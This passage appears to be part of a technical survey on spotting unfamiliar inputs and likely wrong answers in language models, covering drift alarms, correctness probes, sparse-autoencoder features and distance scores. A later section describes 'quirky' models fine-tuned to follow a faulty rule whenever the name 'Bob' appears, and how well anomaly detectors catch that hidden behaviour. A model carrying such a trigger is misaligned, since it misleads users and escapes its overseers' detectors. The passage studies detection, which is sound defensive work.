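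The system then computes a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment and an upper bound on the original error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The bounds hold simultaneously at all steps, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, 25% by default in these experiments. This guarantee holds even if the second model is inaccurate, which only delays the alarm.

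The alarm can come long after the error rate passes the limit. In one test, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters answered a stream of questions, with one checked and 15 unchecked inputs at each step. From step 200, the stream included questions the model could not answer. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, after about 3,500 more inputs. When the system used only the checked answers, the alarm came at step 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, it came at about step 450.

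A company can use this method to decide when to retrain or replace a model, but it doesn't show whether a user should trust the next answer. It also requires a continuing supply of checked answers, whereas an OOD detector can assess a single input as soon as it arrives.

### How many alarms are right

For single inputs, the usefulness of an alarm depends heavily on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are right is

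95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

This detector does very well on the usual measure, AUROC, with a value of 0.99 if its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with equal spread. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions of the two groups, so it doesn't reveal the problem. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on machine-learning uncertainty, considers the area under the precision–recall curve particularly informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs caught.

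With the same detector, 68% of alarms would be correct if 10% of inputs were unfamiliar, but only 2% would be correct if 0.1% of inputs were unfamiliar. Many published tests use similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which makes false alarms a much smaller problem.

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are on unfamiliar inputs. If the model would have answered 40% of these inputs correctly, only 57 alarms, or about 10% of the total, prevent a wrong answer on these inputs. Some of the 495 false alarms will also prevent wrong answers, but if the score is unrelated to correctness on familiar inputs, they will do so only by chance.

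The 5% false-alarm rate comes from the common practice of setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar data. A developer can choose a stricter threshold. With the same two normal distributions, a detector that flagged only 0.8% of familiar inputs would be right in half of its alarms, but it would catch about 81% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 95%.

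## Correctness probes on hidden states, and how they fare on unfamiliar input

A correctness probe is a small classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, that predicts from a language model's hidden states whether the model's answer is correct. OOD detectors aren't trained on which answers were right, so they flag many inputs that the model would have answered correctly. Like Mahalanobis distance, a probe uses the model's hidden states but applies its own rule to turn them into a score.

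### How a probe is built

The developer collects questions with known answers, lets the model answer them, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves a hidden state h from each answer. A linear probe then computes

p(correct | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

This is the same formula as for the binary classifier that separates familiar texts from outside examples, and training sets the weights w and the constant b in the same way. The only difference is that the labels mark whether an answer was right instead of where a text came from. The language model does not change, and scoring a new answer adds very little computation.

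Like a distance score, a probe can use information missing from the output probabilities, as Liang and colleagues note. But the probe must first be trained on labeled answers.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an early version of a correctness probe. The researchers added an output to their model, separate from the next-token logits, and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The labels are specific to one model, since different models know different things. The researchers also tried asking the model to state the probability as a percentage, hoping this would generalize better to new kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they kept the added output.

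Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements instead of questions. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed the statements to OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B and recorded hidden states from five of each model's 32 layers. Their probe, SAPLMA, is a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about one topic.

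A statement can be unfamiliar in ways other than its topic. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's later finding that such probes do not generalize to text containing negations.

### Moving away from the probe's training data

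Earlier studies disagreed about how well probes work on new data. Stacey and colleagues reviewed them and found that no two used the same combination of test sets and 54% tested only one type of shift. They then trained more than 2,000 probes under matched conditions, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

Every probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples. What varied was how closely those examples resembled the test data. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the five training sets were:

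- 1,800 other TriviaQA questions
- 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarization
- 1,800 medical questions from one dataset, MedQUAD
- 600 examples from each of three summarization datasets
- 1,800 summaries of chat dialogues

The other two short-answer tests used science questions and CoQA's conversations about stories. The three long-answer tests used biomedical questions from PubMedQA and two sets of news summaries. Reference answers average about two words in the short-answer datasets and 37.5 words in the long-answer ones. For the summaries, the "other task" was question answering.

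A separate model, AlignScore, rated how consistent each output was with the reference answer. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for a SAPLMA probe that uses the middle layer's hidden states, averaged over the three datasets of each type. The last row gives the ratio for plain sequence probability, which needs no training.

| Training data for the probe | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
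|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, this probe did worse than sequence probability in every shifted setting, and with Gemma it did worse even on data from its own training source. Some probes with more elaborate designs did far worse under shift. One that feeds the model's attention patterns into a two-layer transformer scored 0.63 with Llama when trained on the test dataset and −0.36 when trained on one dataset from the other task. The negative score means it put answers in the wrong order more often than the right one.

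Performance doesn't fall steadily from row to row. Probes trained on several sets of summaries did better on short questions than probes trained on medical questions, although the medical questions were nominally the same task. The gap is clearest on CoQA, where the scores for Llama were 0.33 and 0.03 respectively. A CoQA prompt includes the story that contains the answer, much as a summarization prompt includes the article, so the two tasks may be more alike than their names suggest. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including the variety of training data, answer length and task difficulty.

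Each of the main results also comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated one shifted setting five times, the average over three datasets had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs. Small differences between rows are therefore unreliable, but the fall from the first row is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

More training data did not solve the problem. When the Llama probe was trained on the other task, quadrupling the examples raised its score only from 0.30 to 0.32 on a smaller group of tests, and doubling them lowered it to 0.17. Ready-made probes that a different team had trained on 10,000 examples, with labels for individual names and facts, scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair because those probes were built to check individual items in a text, but here they had to judge whole answers.

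### Why long answers suffer most

In the table, probes for long answers lose nearly all their value when the training data change. This is partly because long answers are hard to mark. One of the researchers compared pairs of outputs by hand, and AlignScore's choices matched that person's much less for news summaries than for short answers. Agreement was 0.32 for the summaries and 0.84 for both trivia and science questions, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). These are rough estimates because each dataset had only 50 pairs.

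An answer's form also affects its AlignScore. On PubMedQA, Llama sometimes answered only "yes" or "no" and sometimes added an explanation, and the one-word answers scored low. A probe trained on these scores partly learns to recognize short answers, which is of little use for judging a news summary.

The results depend heavily on which judge marks the answers. Stacey and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark PubMedQA answers for both training and testing. Probes scored 0.69 when trained on PubMedQA, 0.31 when trained on nine other datasets and 0.46 when trained on summaries. When AlignScore marked the test answers instead, the same three probes scored −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13. So performance on long answers falls under shift, but the fall to roughly chance level in the table depends on how the researchers measured correctness. GPT-5 agreed with the human comparisons of summaries somewhat better than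 AlignScore did, at 0.52, but the sample is too small to settle which judge is better.

### The signal stays but its direction changes

Stacey and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on new data, it is because the relationship between the hidden states and correctness differs from one kind of data to another. They reject the explanation that the hidden states for the new data contain no information about correctness, because a linear probe trained on that data can still perform well on it.

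A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on trivia questions, right answers have hidden states near (1, 0) and wrong ones near (−1, 0). A probe with w = (2, 0) and b = 0 gives right answers about an 88% probability of being correct and wrong ones about 12%. Now suppose that on summaries, good outputs have hidden states near (3, 1) and bad ones near (3, −1). The two groups are as far apart as before, but they differ only in the second coordinate, which has zero weight in the probe. The probe therefore gives all the summaries about 99.8%. A new probe with w = (0, 2) and b = 0 would separate the good summaries from the bad ones.

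The researchers looked for this pattern in Llama's hidden states by reducing each state to the two dimensions that best predicted correctness on the training examples. They then measured how strongly these predictions correlated with correctness on the test data.

| Training data | TriviaQA | Science questions | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.26 | 0.46 | −0.07 |
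| Summaries | 0.27 | 0.25 | −0.09 |

The dimensions learned from nine other datasets predicted correctness well on the training examples from those datasets, with a correlation of 0.62, but not at all on PubMedQA. The signal for PubMedQA was also weaker to begin with.

This evidence shows that each kind of data has some usable signal, but not that the model has one general representation of being right. A probe trained afresh on PubMedQA can use anything that correlates with correct answers there, such as the length of the reply or the difficulty of the subject, and those cues may have no equivalent in trivia. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. It tested SAPLMA and other probes on altered versions of true and false statements, using perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was. However,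 it chose the layer for each SAPLMA probe using the original statements, so another layer might have worked better on the altered ones.

### A probe has familiar territory of its own

Like the language model's training loss, the probe's is an average over its training examples, so it places no constraint on the probe's output for other hidden states. SAPLMA is also a ReLU network, a type that Hein and colleagues proved can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A language model with a probe therefore has two reference distributions, the model's training text and the probe's labeled examples, and an input can be familiar under only one of them.

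An input can be ordinary for a model but out-of-distribution for the probe that checks it. For example, Llama handles trivia questions well enough for its own sequence probability to predict errors, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.69. A probe trained on dialogue summaries, with no trivia questions among its examples, scores 0.33.

This weakness doesn't show up when a probe is tested on data from its own training source. Averaged over six models and three datasets, probes on the middle layer scored 0.59 on familiar data and probes on the last layer scored 0.55. When the training data came from the other task, the scores were 0.20 and 0.05. Probes that averaged the hidden states over the whole answer scored 0.59 on familiar data, and those that used only the last token scored 0.57. With training data from the other task, they scored 0.20 and 0.08. A developer who tested only on familiar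 data could easily choose the worse design. The probe's architecture made little difference, except that some linear probes generalized less well.

Stacey and colleagues use an OOD detector to decide when to trust the probe. Their method, Hybrid Back-Off, computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new example from the probe's training data and finds its rank r among the N training distances, so that R = r / (N + 1) is close to 0 for the most typical examples and close to 1 for the least. The weight given to sequence probability is

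weight = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the rest. An example with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe. Beyond the median training distance the method ignores the probe entirely, which is cautious, because half of the probe's own training examples lie beyond that point.

On short answers with Llama, this combination scored 0.66 when the training and test data matched, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability. It scored 0.61 with nine other training datasets and 0.57 in the remaining settings, where it reproduced sequence probability. Distance predicts errors poorly within one kind of question, but here it is used to detect a change in the kind of question, which is easier. The method depends on a good fallback score. On long answers, sequence probability was no better than chance, and the combination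 scored 0.20 even on familiar data, compared with 0.32 for the probe. As described, the method also cannot score a single answer on its own, because it converts both scores to ranks within the whole test set.

### Features for known and unknown names

Correctness probes are trained to predict whether an answer is right, but hidden states may also carry information about how familiar the input is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using sparse autoencoders to split each hidden state into learned features.

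They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. If the model got at least two facts right, they labeled the name "known". If it got everything wrong, they labeled it "unknown", and they discarded the cases in between. For each feature, they then computed

separation = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

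A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They scored each feature on four types of name and kept the one with the highest minimum score. They found a feature for known names the same way, with the signs reversed. The best features were in the middle layers, as were the most robust correctness probes.

In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cut-off.

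These features affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names while adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state:

h_new = h + αd

Adding the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question, and could make it refuse even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals. For example, the model originally declined to answer about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but made up an answer once the feature was added. The multiple α was about twice the usual length of the hidden state, and such a large addition might disturb the model in other ways. The reverse experiment is more persuasive. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no part of it could add to the hidden state in the unknown-name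 direction. The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, yet their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning used an existing mechanism. They also found part of how it works. When the model recalls a fact, some attention heads normally copy information about a name to the end of the prompt, and the unknown-name feature suppresses their attention to the name.

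The labels for these features measure recall, so the features are not strictly a built-in OOD detector. A name that occurred many times in the training text counts as unknown if the model can't produce the facts, and a rare name could count as known if the model guesses two facts correctly. Recall may be the more useful label for deciding whether to trust an answer. It also covers real but obscure names, which tests with invented names leave out. The songs released after the cut-off give some direct evidence about familiarity, although some of their titles may have appeared in the training text with other meanings. The researchers caution that this self-knowledge may be specific to recalling facts, and a feature for names might not respond to a familiar name in an unfamiliar kind of task.

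### Measuring unfamiliarity with a sparse autoencoder

Suresh and colleagues use sparse autoencoders without looking for a particular feature. Their OOD score, which they call an energy score, adds the error in rebuilding a hidden state h to a measure of how unusual its active features are:

energy = ‖h − ĥ‖² / s + Σ_i z_i ln((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state, s is the median squared error on the autoencoder's training data, z_i is the strength of feature i, and p_i is how often that feature is active in training. A feature active half the time adds nothing, because ln(0.5/0.5) is zero, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 per unit of strength.

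The clearest tests use the small GPT-2 model trained only on children's stories, because typos are new to it. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean stories from ones with typos.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Entropy, the only confidence score of the three, performed close to chance when 20% of the words had typos. At that level, the correlation between any two scores was between -0.09 and 0.09, so the energy score and Mahalanobis distance are not redundant. When 80% of the words had typos, the correlation between those two was 0.66, presumably because text that corrupted is unusual in almost every respect.

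The score also responds to style. Its average was 528 for the children's stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare.

Its relation to correctness is less clear. As typos were added to the exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell and the number of active features rose. But these are averages for each level of typos, so we can't tell from them whether, among questions with the same share of typos, the model got the ones with unusual features wrong.

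A second experiment tried to improve answers by making unusual hidden states more typical. The researchers asked Llama questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors, and fine-tuned it to move its hidden states on these passages towards their average on the clean versions. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the faulty passages, and from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean ones. The gap between the two hardly changed, which suggests that most of the improvement had little to do with unfamiliarity.

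### OOD scores as tests of reasoning

Because probes need labeled examples, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues looked for a score that could be computed from hidden states without training a probe. They adapted two OOD scores from image classification to detect wrong answers. They argue that a language model inventing an answer resembles a classifier that is shown a new kind of object and must still choose one of its known labels, and that both problems reduce to measuring the model's uncertainty.

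Their more successful score treats each token in the vocabulary as a label. The final hidden state h lies in the region where the most probable token, ĉ, has the highest logit. The score measures how far h would have to move before another token c overtook it:

distance(h, c) = |(w_ĉ − w_c)·h + (b_ĉ − b_c)| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

The vectors w and constants b are the output layer's parameters for each token. The score divides this distance by the distance of h from an estimate of the average hidden state in training, then averages the result over the most probable alternatives and over all the tokens of the answer. A small score counts as a sign of error because it means that slight changes to the hidden states would have altered many of the tokens.

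The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether an answer is right. CSQA contains common-sense questions, GSM8K grade-school mathematics and AQuA multiple-choice mathematics.

| Score | Llama 3.2 3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen 2.5 7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
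| P(True) | 0.477 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Boundary distance | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

Boundary distance beat perplexity in all six cases while adding about 2% to the time per token. Semantic entropy was at a disadvantage here because it had only three samples per question, and samples are harder to compare when many valid lines of reasoning lead to the same answer. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues say their scores' advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long.

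Despite its origin, this score uses familiar data only through the estimated average. The numerator of the distance formula is the gap between two logits, the same gap that softmax turns into confidence. Suppose that two tokens have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) with no constants, and that the estimated average is (0, 0), as it is for this Llama model. A hidden state of (3, 1) has logits of 3 and 1, a boundary distance of 1.41 and a length of 3.16, so its score is 0.45. A hidden state of (30, 10) is ten times as far from the boundary but also ten times as long, so its score is also 0.45. If every hidden state in training had a length of about 3, a Mahalanobis detector would flag the second one, but this score would rate both as equally safe.

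The score therefore avoids one fault of softmax confidence, which rises from 88% to almost 100% between these two points, but it still measures how strongly the model favors one token over the others. The same scores can detect new kinds of object for an image classifier if the classifier tends to favor one class less strongly on them. Hendrycks and Gimpel made this assumption about the maximum softmax probability. The experiments in the table do not test it for language models, because they only label answers as right or wrong and have no separate group of unfamiliar questions. A test of familiarity would compare the score on familiar and unfamiliar questions that the model answered equally well.

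## The case for a separately trained detector, and the objections

Every detector described so far produces a number and leaves open what a system should do with it. One proposal is to give a separately trained detector authority over the model that writes the answers. The argument for it has five steps:

1. A confidence score reliably predicts correctness only on input like the data on which someone trained or tested it.
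2. Learning to predict text does not train a network to check whether an input meets that condition.
3. A component with a different objective, such as measuring distance from reference data, can check it.
4. When the check fails, high confidence is no longer a good reason to show the answer.
5. The component should therefore have the power to stop the answer, or to redirect the question to a search tool, another model or a person.

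Confidence can still predict output quality on unfamiliar input, as perplexity did for translations of computing text and the Koran. But it isn't guaranteed to, and the score alone doesn't show whether it does.

The claim about training is true of pretraining, which rewards a network only for predicting the next token. But the network can still have information about familiarity. The unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma arose in a base model that nobody had trained to recognize unknown names.

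The conclusion also needs a premise about costs. Suppose that a right answer is worth one point, a withheld answer nothing, and a wrong answer minus c points. If the model is right with probability p, showing its answer is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose the model would answer 60% of flagged inputs correctly. The system should show these answers if c is 1, where the threshold is 50%, but withhold them if c is 3, where the threshold is 75%. Redirecting an input to a person is easier to justify than withholding an answer. If a person's answer is worth half a point after accounting for their time, the system should redirect flagged inputs even when c is 1, because the model's own answers are worth only 0.2 points each on average.

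### A devil's advocate in the brain

Some authors argue for a separate critic by comparing language models with the brain. After a stroke that paralyzes one side of the body, some patients deny that anything is wrong, a condition called anosognosia. In *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression*, the neurologist Ramachandran (1996) described three experiments on patients with damage to the right hemisphere. When he asked them to use the paralyzed arm, they often gave excuses, such as having arthritis or not feeling like moving it.

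Ramachandran proposed that the left hemisphere normally explains away small discrepancies to keep a person's beliefs consistent. When a discrepancy passes a threshold, a "devil's advocate" in the right hemisphere intervenes and reinterprets the same facts. After some right-hemisphere strokes, this intervention fails. In a podcast interview (You Are Not So Smart, *Transcript*), he said the threshold is needed because anyone who overreacted to every anomaly would quickly become unstable. Developers face a similar trade-off when they choose how many false alarms to accept from a detector.

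Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, apply a similar idea to language models. They prefer to call invented answers "confabulations", because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. In psychiatry, confabulation means producing false details without recognizing them as false. Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for answers that change from sample to sample. Confabulation often accompanies right-hemisphere damage, so Smith and colleagues compare a language model to a left hemisphere working unchecked. They recommend human oversight for medical uses and expected systems of several specialized models to follow, but they do not propose a trained detector.

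The clinical evidence supports part of this account. *Delusions and the Right Hemisphere* (2017) cites a review of 61 published cases in which a brain lesion was followed by delusional misidentification, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced a relative. The right hemisphere had lesions in 92% of the cases, and the right frontal lobe in 63%. In another study it describes, people retold stories that contained nonsensical details. Healthy people and patients with left-hemisphere damage looked puzzled and left the details out, while patients with right-hemisphere damage accepted them and added justifications. Putting cold water in the left ear, which mainly activates the right hemisphere, can also briefly relieve denial of paralysis.

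But the 92% figure doesn't show how often right-hemisphere damage leads to delusions, and the review notes that such damage sometimes occurs without them. It calls the evidence for the right hemisphere's role circumstantial. Comparing the hemispheres is also difficult because left-hemisphere damage often impairs speech. According to *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, researchers may have underestimated how often patients with left-hemisphere damage deny their paralysis.

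Other findings challenge the idea that the right hemisphere has a special role in self-awareness. Patients with right-hemisphere damage often fail to notice things on their left, a condition called neglect. The survey in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* suggests that these patients are unaware of their neglect more often than of their paralysis. It interprets this as a general tendency of the right hemisphere to be unaware of disorders caused by its own lesions.

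The brain may not have a single anomaly detector. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, cite two studies that found damage to several long-range pathways in patients who denied their paralysis. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, which tested 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, describes it as unclear whether this denial comes from a fault in monitoring movement or from general faults in attention and belief updating. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports a link between false memories and another area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

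The analogy also suggests different designs depending on which condition is used. Hirstein, in *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, names anosognosia, Korsakoff's syndrome and the split brain as the conditions that most often produce confabulation. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with heavy drinking, may fill gaps in memory with events that never happened. Not all patients with memory loss do this, and spontaneous confabulation probably also requires damage to the frontal lobes. A gap in knowledge and a failure to notice it therefore seem to be separate faults. A patient who confabulates resembles a model that names a plant's native country when it has no information about the plant.

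If a language model's hidden states contain information that the model can't use when it answers, a better connection to those states would help more than a separate detector. Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres, show this kind of failure. In a well-known experiment by Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snow scene while his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken claw. His left hand chose a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His brain contained the real reason, but the part that spoke had no access to it.

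The comparison with anosognosia is also limited because a patient who denies being paralyzed ignores available evidence, such as the arm not moving when the patient is asked to move it, while a question about an invented species may contain no contradiction for a critic to notice. The closest counterpart to Ramachandran's devil's advocate is therefore a program that checks an answer against a database and suggests a correction. An OOD detector only scores how unusual the input is. The two hemispheres also develop together and share most of their experience, so the brain provides little evidence that a critic needs separate training.

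### Experiments with quirky models

More direct evidence comes from experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob's rule placed a city in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude was greater than zero, which confuses north with east. They trained eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models.

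They then tried to detect Bob's way of answering without showing the detector any examples of it. The reference data were Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. For every layer, they trained a probe to predict Alice's answer. They combined the probes' outputs into one vector per question and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the reference data. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter.

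The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most of the arithmetic datasets and lowest on three other datasets, where the models' behaviour for Alice and Bob differed less. The hidden states also contained information that the models' answers did not show. Probes trained only on Alice's easy questions predicted the correct answers to Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.79. Comparable probes reached 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, and probes trained on Bob's own answers reached 0.53.

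These results show that a detector can recognize a departure from a trusted way of answering, but not that it can recognize questions outside the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning had made Bob's prompts familiar to the model, so they were unfamiliar only to the detector.

In the original test, a detector could also succeed by responding to the name Bob and ignoring how the model reached its answer. In a follow-up, EleutherAI used varied names for each character and kept the test names out of the reference data. This made detection harder on some datasets. With Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC was 0.87 for detectors that saw only the reference data and 0.94 for a detector that could also examine the whole unlabeled test set before scoring it.

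*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) repeated these tests and added Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The best average AUROCs for Llama were 0.76 with reference data alone and 0.79 with access to the test set. The table gives the average AUROC over many detectors and layers, followed by the best single result.

| Dataset | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
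|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best results are optimistic because the researchers could identify the best detector only after seeing the test results. The detectors performed poorly for Llama on the test questions about hemispheres and sentence pairs because Llama had not learned to answer those differently for Bob, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and reviews, but the detectors still performed poorly there.

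Bob's faulty rules often give the right answer by accident, and the detectors worked whether or not his answer was wrong. With Mistral, Mahalanobis distance separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.828 when their answers would match and 0.790 when they would differ. These detectors therefore respond to how the model produces an answer, and a system that withheld every flagged answer would discard many correct ones.

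One comparison favours a separate detector. Johnston and colleagues also measured uncertainty by repeating each question with a suggested answer and recording how much the model's response changed. This score had an average AUROC of 0.506, about chance, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. The model applied Bob's rule about as steadily as it answered for Alice, so the difference was detectable only in its hidden states. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

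### The detector's own familiar territory

A detector is also trained on particular data, so its scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar input for the same reason a language model's confidence may be. Adding a second detector to check the first would repeat the problem.

For example, the quirky models should behave normally on Alice's hard questions, but these questions differ from the easy ones in the reference data. When EleutherAI plotted the hidden states for questions about city populations, one direction separated Bob's questions from Alice's. Another separated Alice's hard questions from the easy reference questions, possibly because it represented the size of the city.

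A simplified example shows how this could affect a deployed system. Suppose the reference vectors have a mean of (0, 0) and a variance of 1 in each direction. Alice's hard questions are centred on (0, 4) and Bob's on (6, 4), with the same variance. The squared distances from the reference mean to these centres are 16 and 52, so the detector separates the two groups almost perfectly. But with a threshold of 5.99, which accepts 95% of the easy questions, it flags nearly all the hard questions from both characters. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it is calculated without choosing a threshold. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one may be difficult when the only trusted examples are easy.

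A change in the reference data can also spoil the ranking. In a dataset of science questions, the correct label was "true" for more than 99% of easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of hard ones. The best detector reached only 0.642 with Mistral. The labels changed just as sharply in the population questions, but some detectors still worked almost perfectly with the same model.

One reply to the objection is that detectors can fail in a safer direction. Suppose a single measurement x averages 0 for familiar inputs and 4 for a collection of outside examples, with a variance of 1 in both groups. A binary classifier trained on equal numbers of each learns a logit for "familiar" of

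8 − 4x

At x = −20, far from both groups, the logit is 88, so the classifier gives a probability of almost 1 that the input is familiar. The squared Mahalanobis distance there is 400, which triggers an alarm. A distance-based detector flags any input far enough from the reference data, even if it was never given an example of that kind of input.

This reply works for separately trained detectors that measure distance, but not for every detector with a different objective. It also applies only to inputs whose vectors lie far from the reference vectors, so much of the problem becomes getting the network that computes the vectors to place out-of-distribution inputs far away.

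A check that does not depend on resemblance to past data can end the regress. For example, a taxonomic database can settle whether a species name exists, even if no one has asked about it before. This works only for claims that someone has recorded, and the system still has to look up the right record. For other questions, a person may have to make the final check, as Smith and colleagues propose for medicine.

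### When both components miss the same case

An imperfect detector can be useful if it catches errors that the confidence score misses. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a method for finding out what a model knows can help without being more accurate than existing sources, as long as its errors are not strongly correlated with theirs.

Suppose a confidence score misses 40% of wrong answers on unfamiliar input and a detector misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the wrong answers. If the confidence score also misses every error the detector misses, both miss 20%. The detector is still useful in that case, but the confidence score adds nothing to it.

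For miss rates a and b, the general formula is

share missed by both = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of miss. With these miss rates, a correlation of 0.3 raises the share that both components miss from 8% to about 14%, and a correlation of 0.61 makes the overlap complete. A modest correlation can therefore remove much of the benefit of a second component, which still adds false alarms. If each component wrongly flags 5% of good answers, independently of the other, together they flag 9.75%.

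Detectors that use the same hidden states often succeed and fail on the same tasks. Across datasets and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of a score comparing each vector with its neighbours, and 0.99 with that of a count of sparse-autoencoder features new to the detector. These correlations don't give a value for ρ, because they compare average performance, and two detectors with the same AUROC could still miss different questions.

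Attribution patching provides a different kind of measurement, an estimate of how much each attention head affects the model's choice between "yes" and "no". A detector based on these effects had a lower correlation, 0.60, with Mahalanobis distance on the hidden states. The table gives EleutherAI's results for Mistral, showing the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance for each kind of measurement and for two ways of combining them.

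| Measurement | Sentence pairs | Hemisphere of cities | Average over all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.568 | 0.988 | 0.871 |
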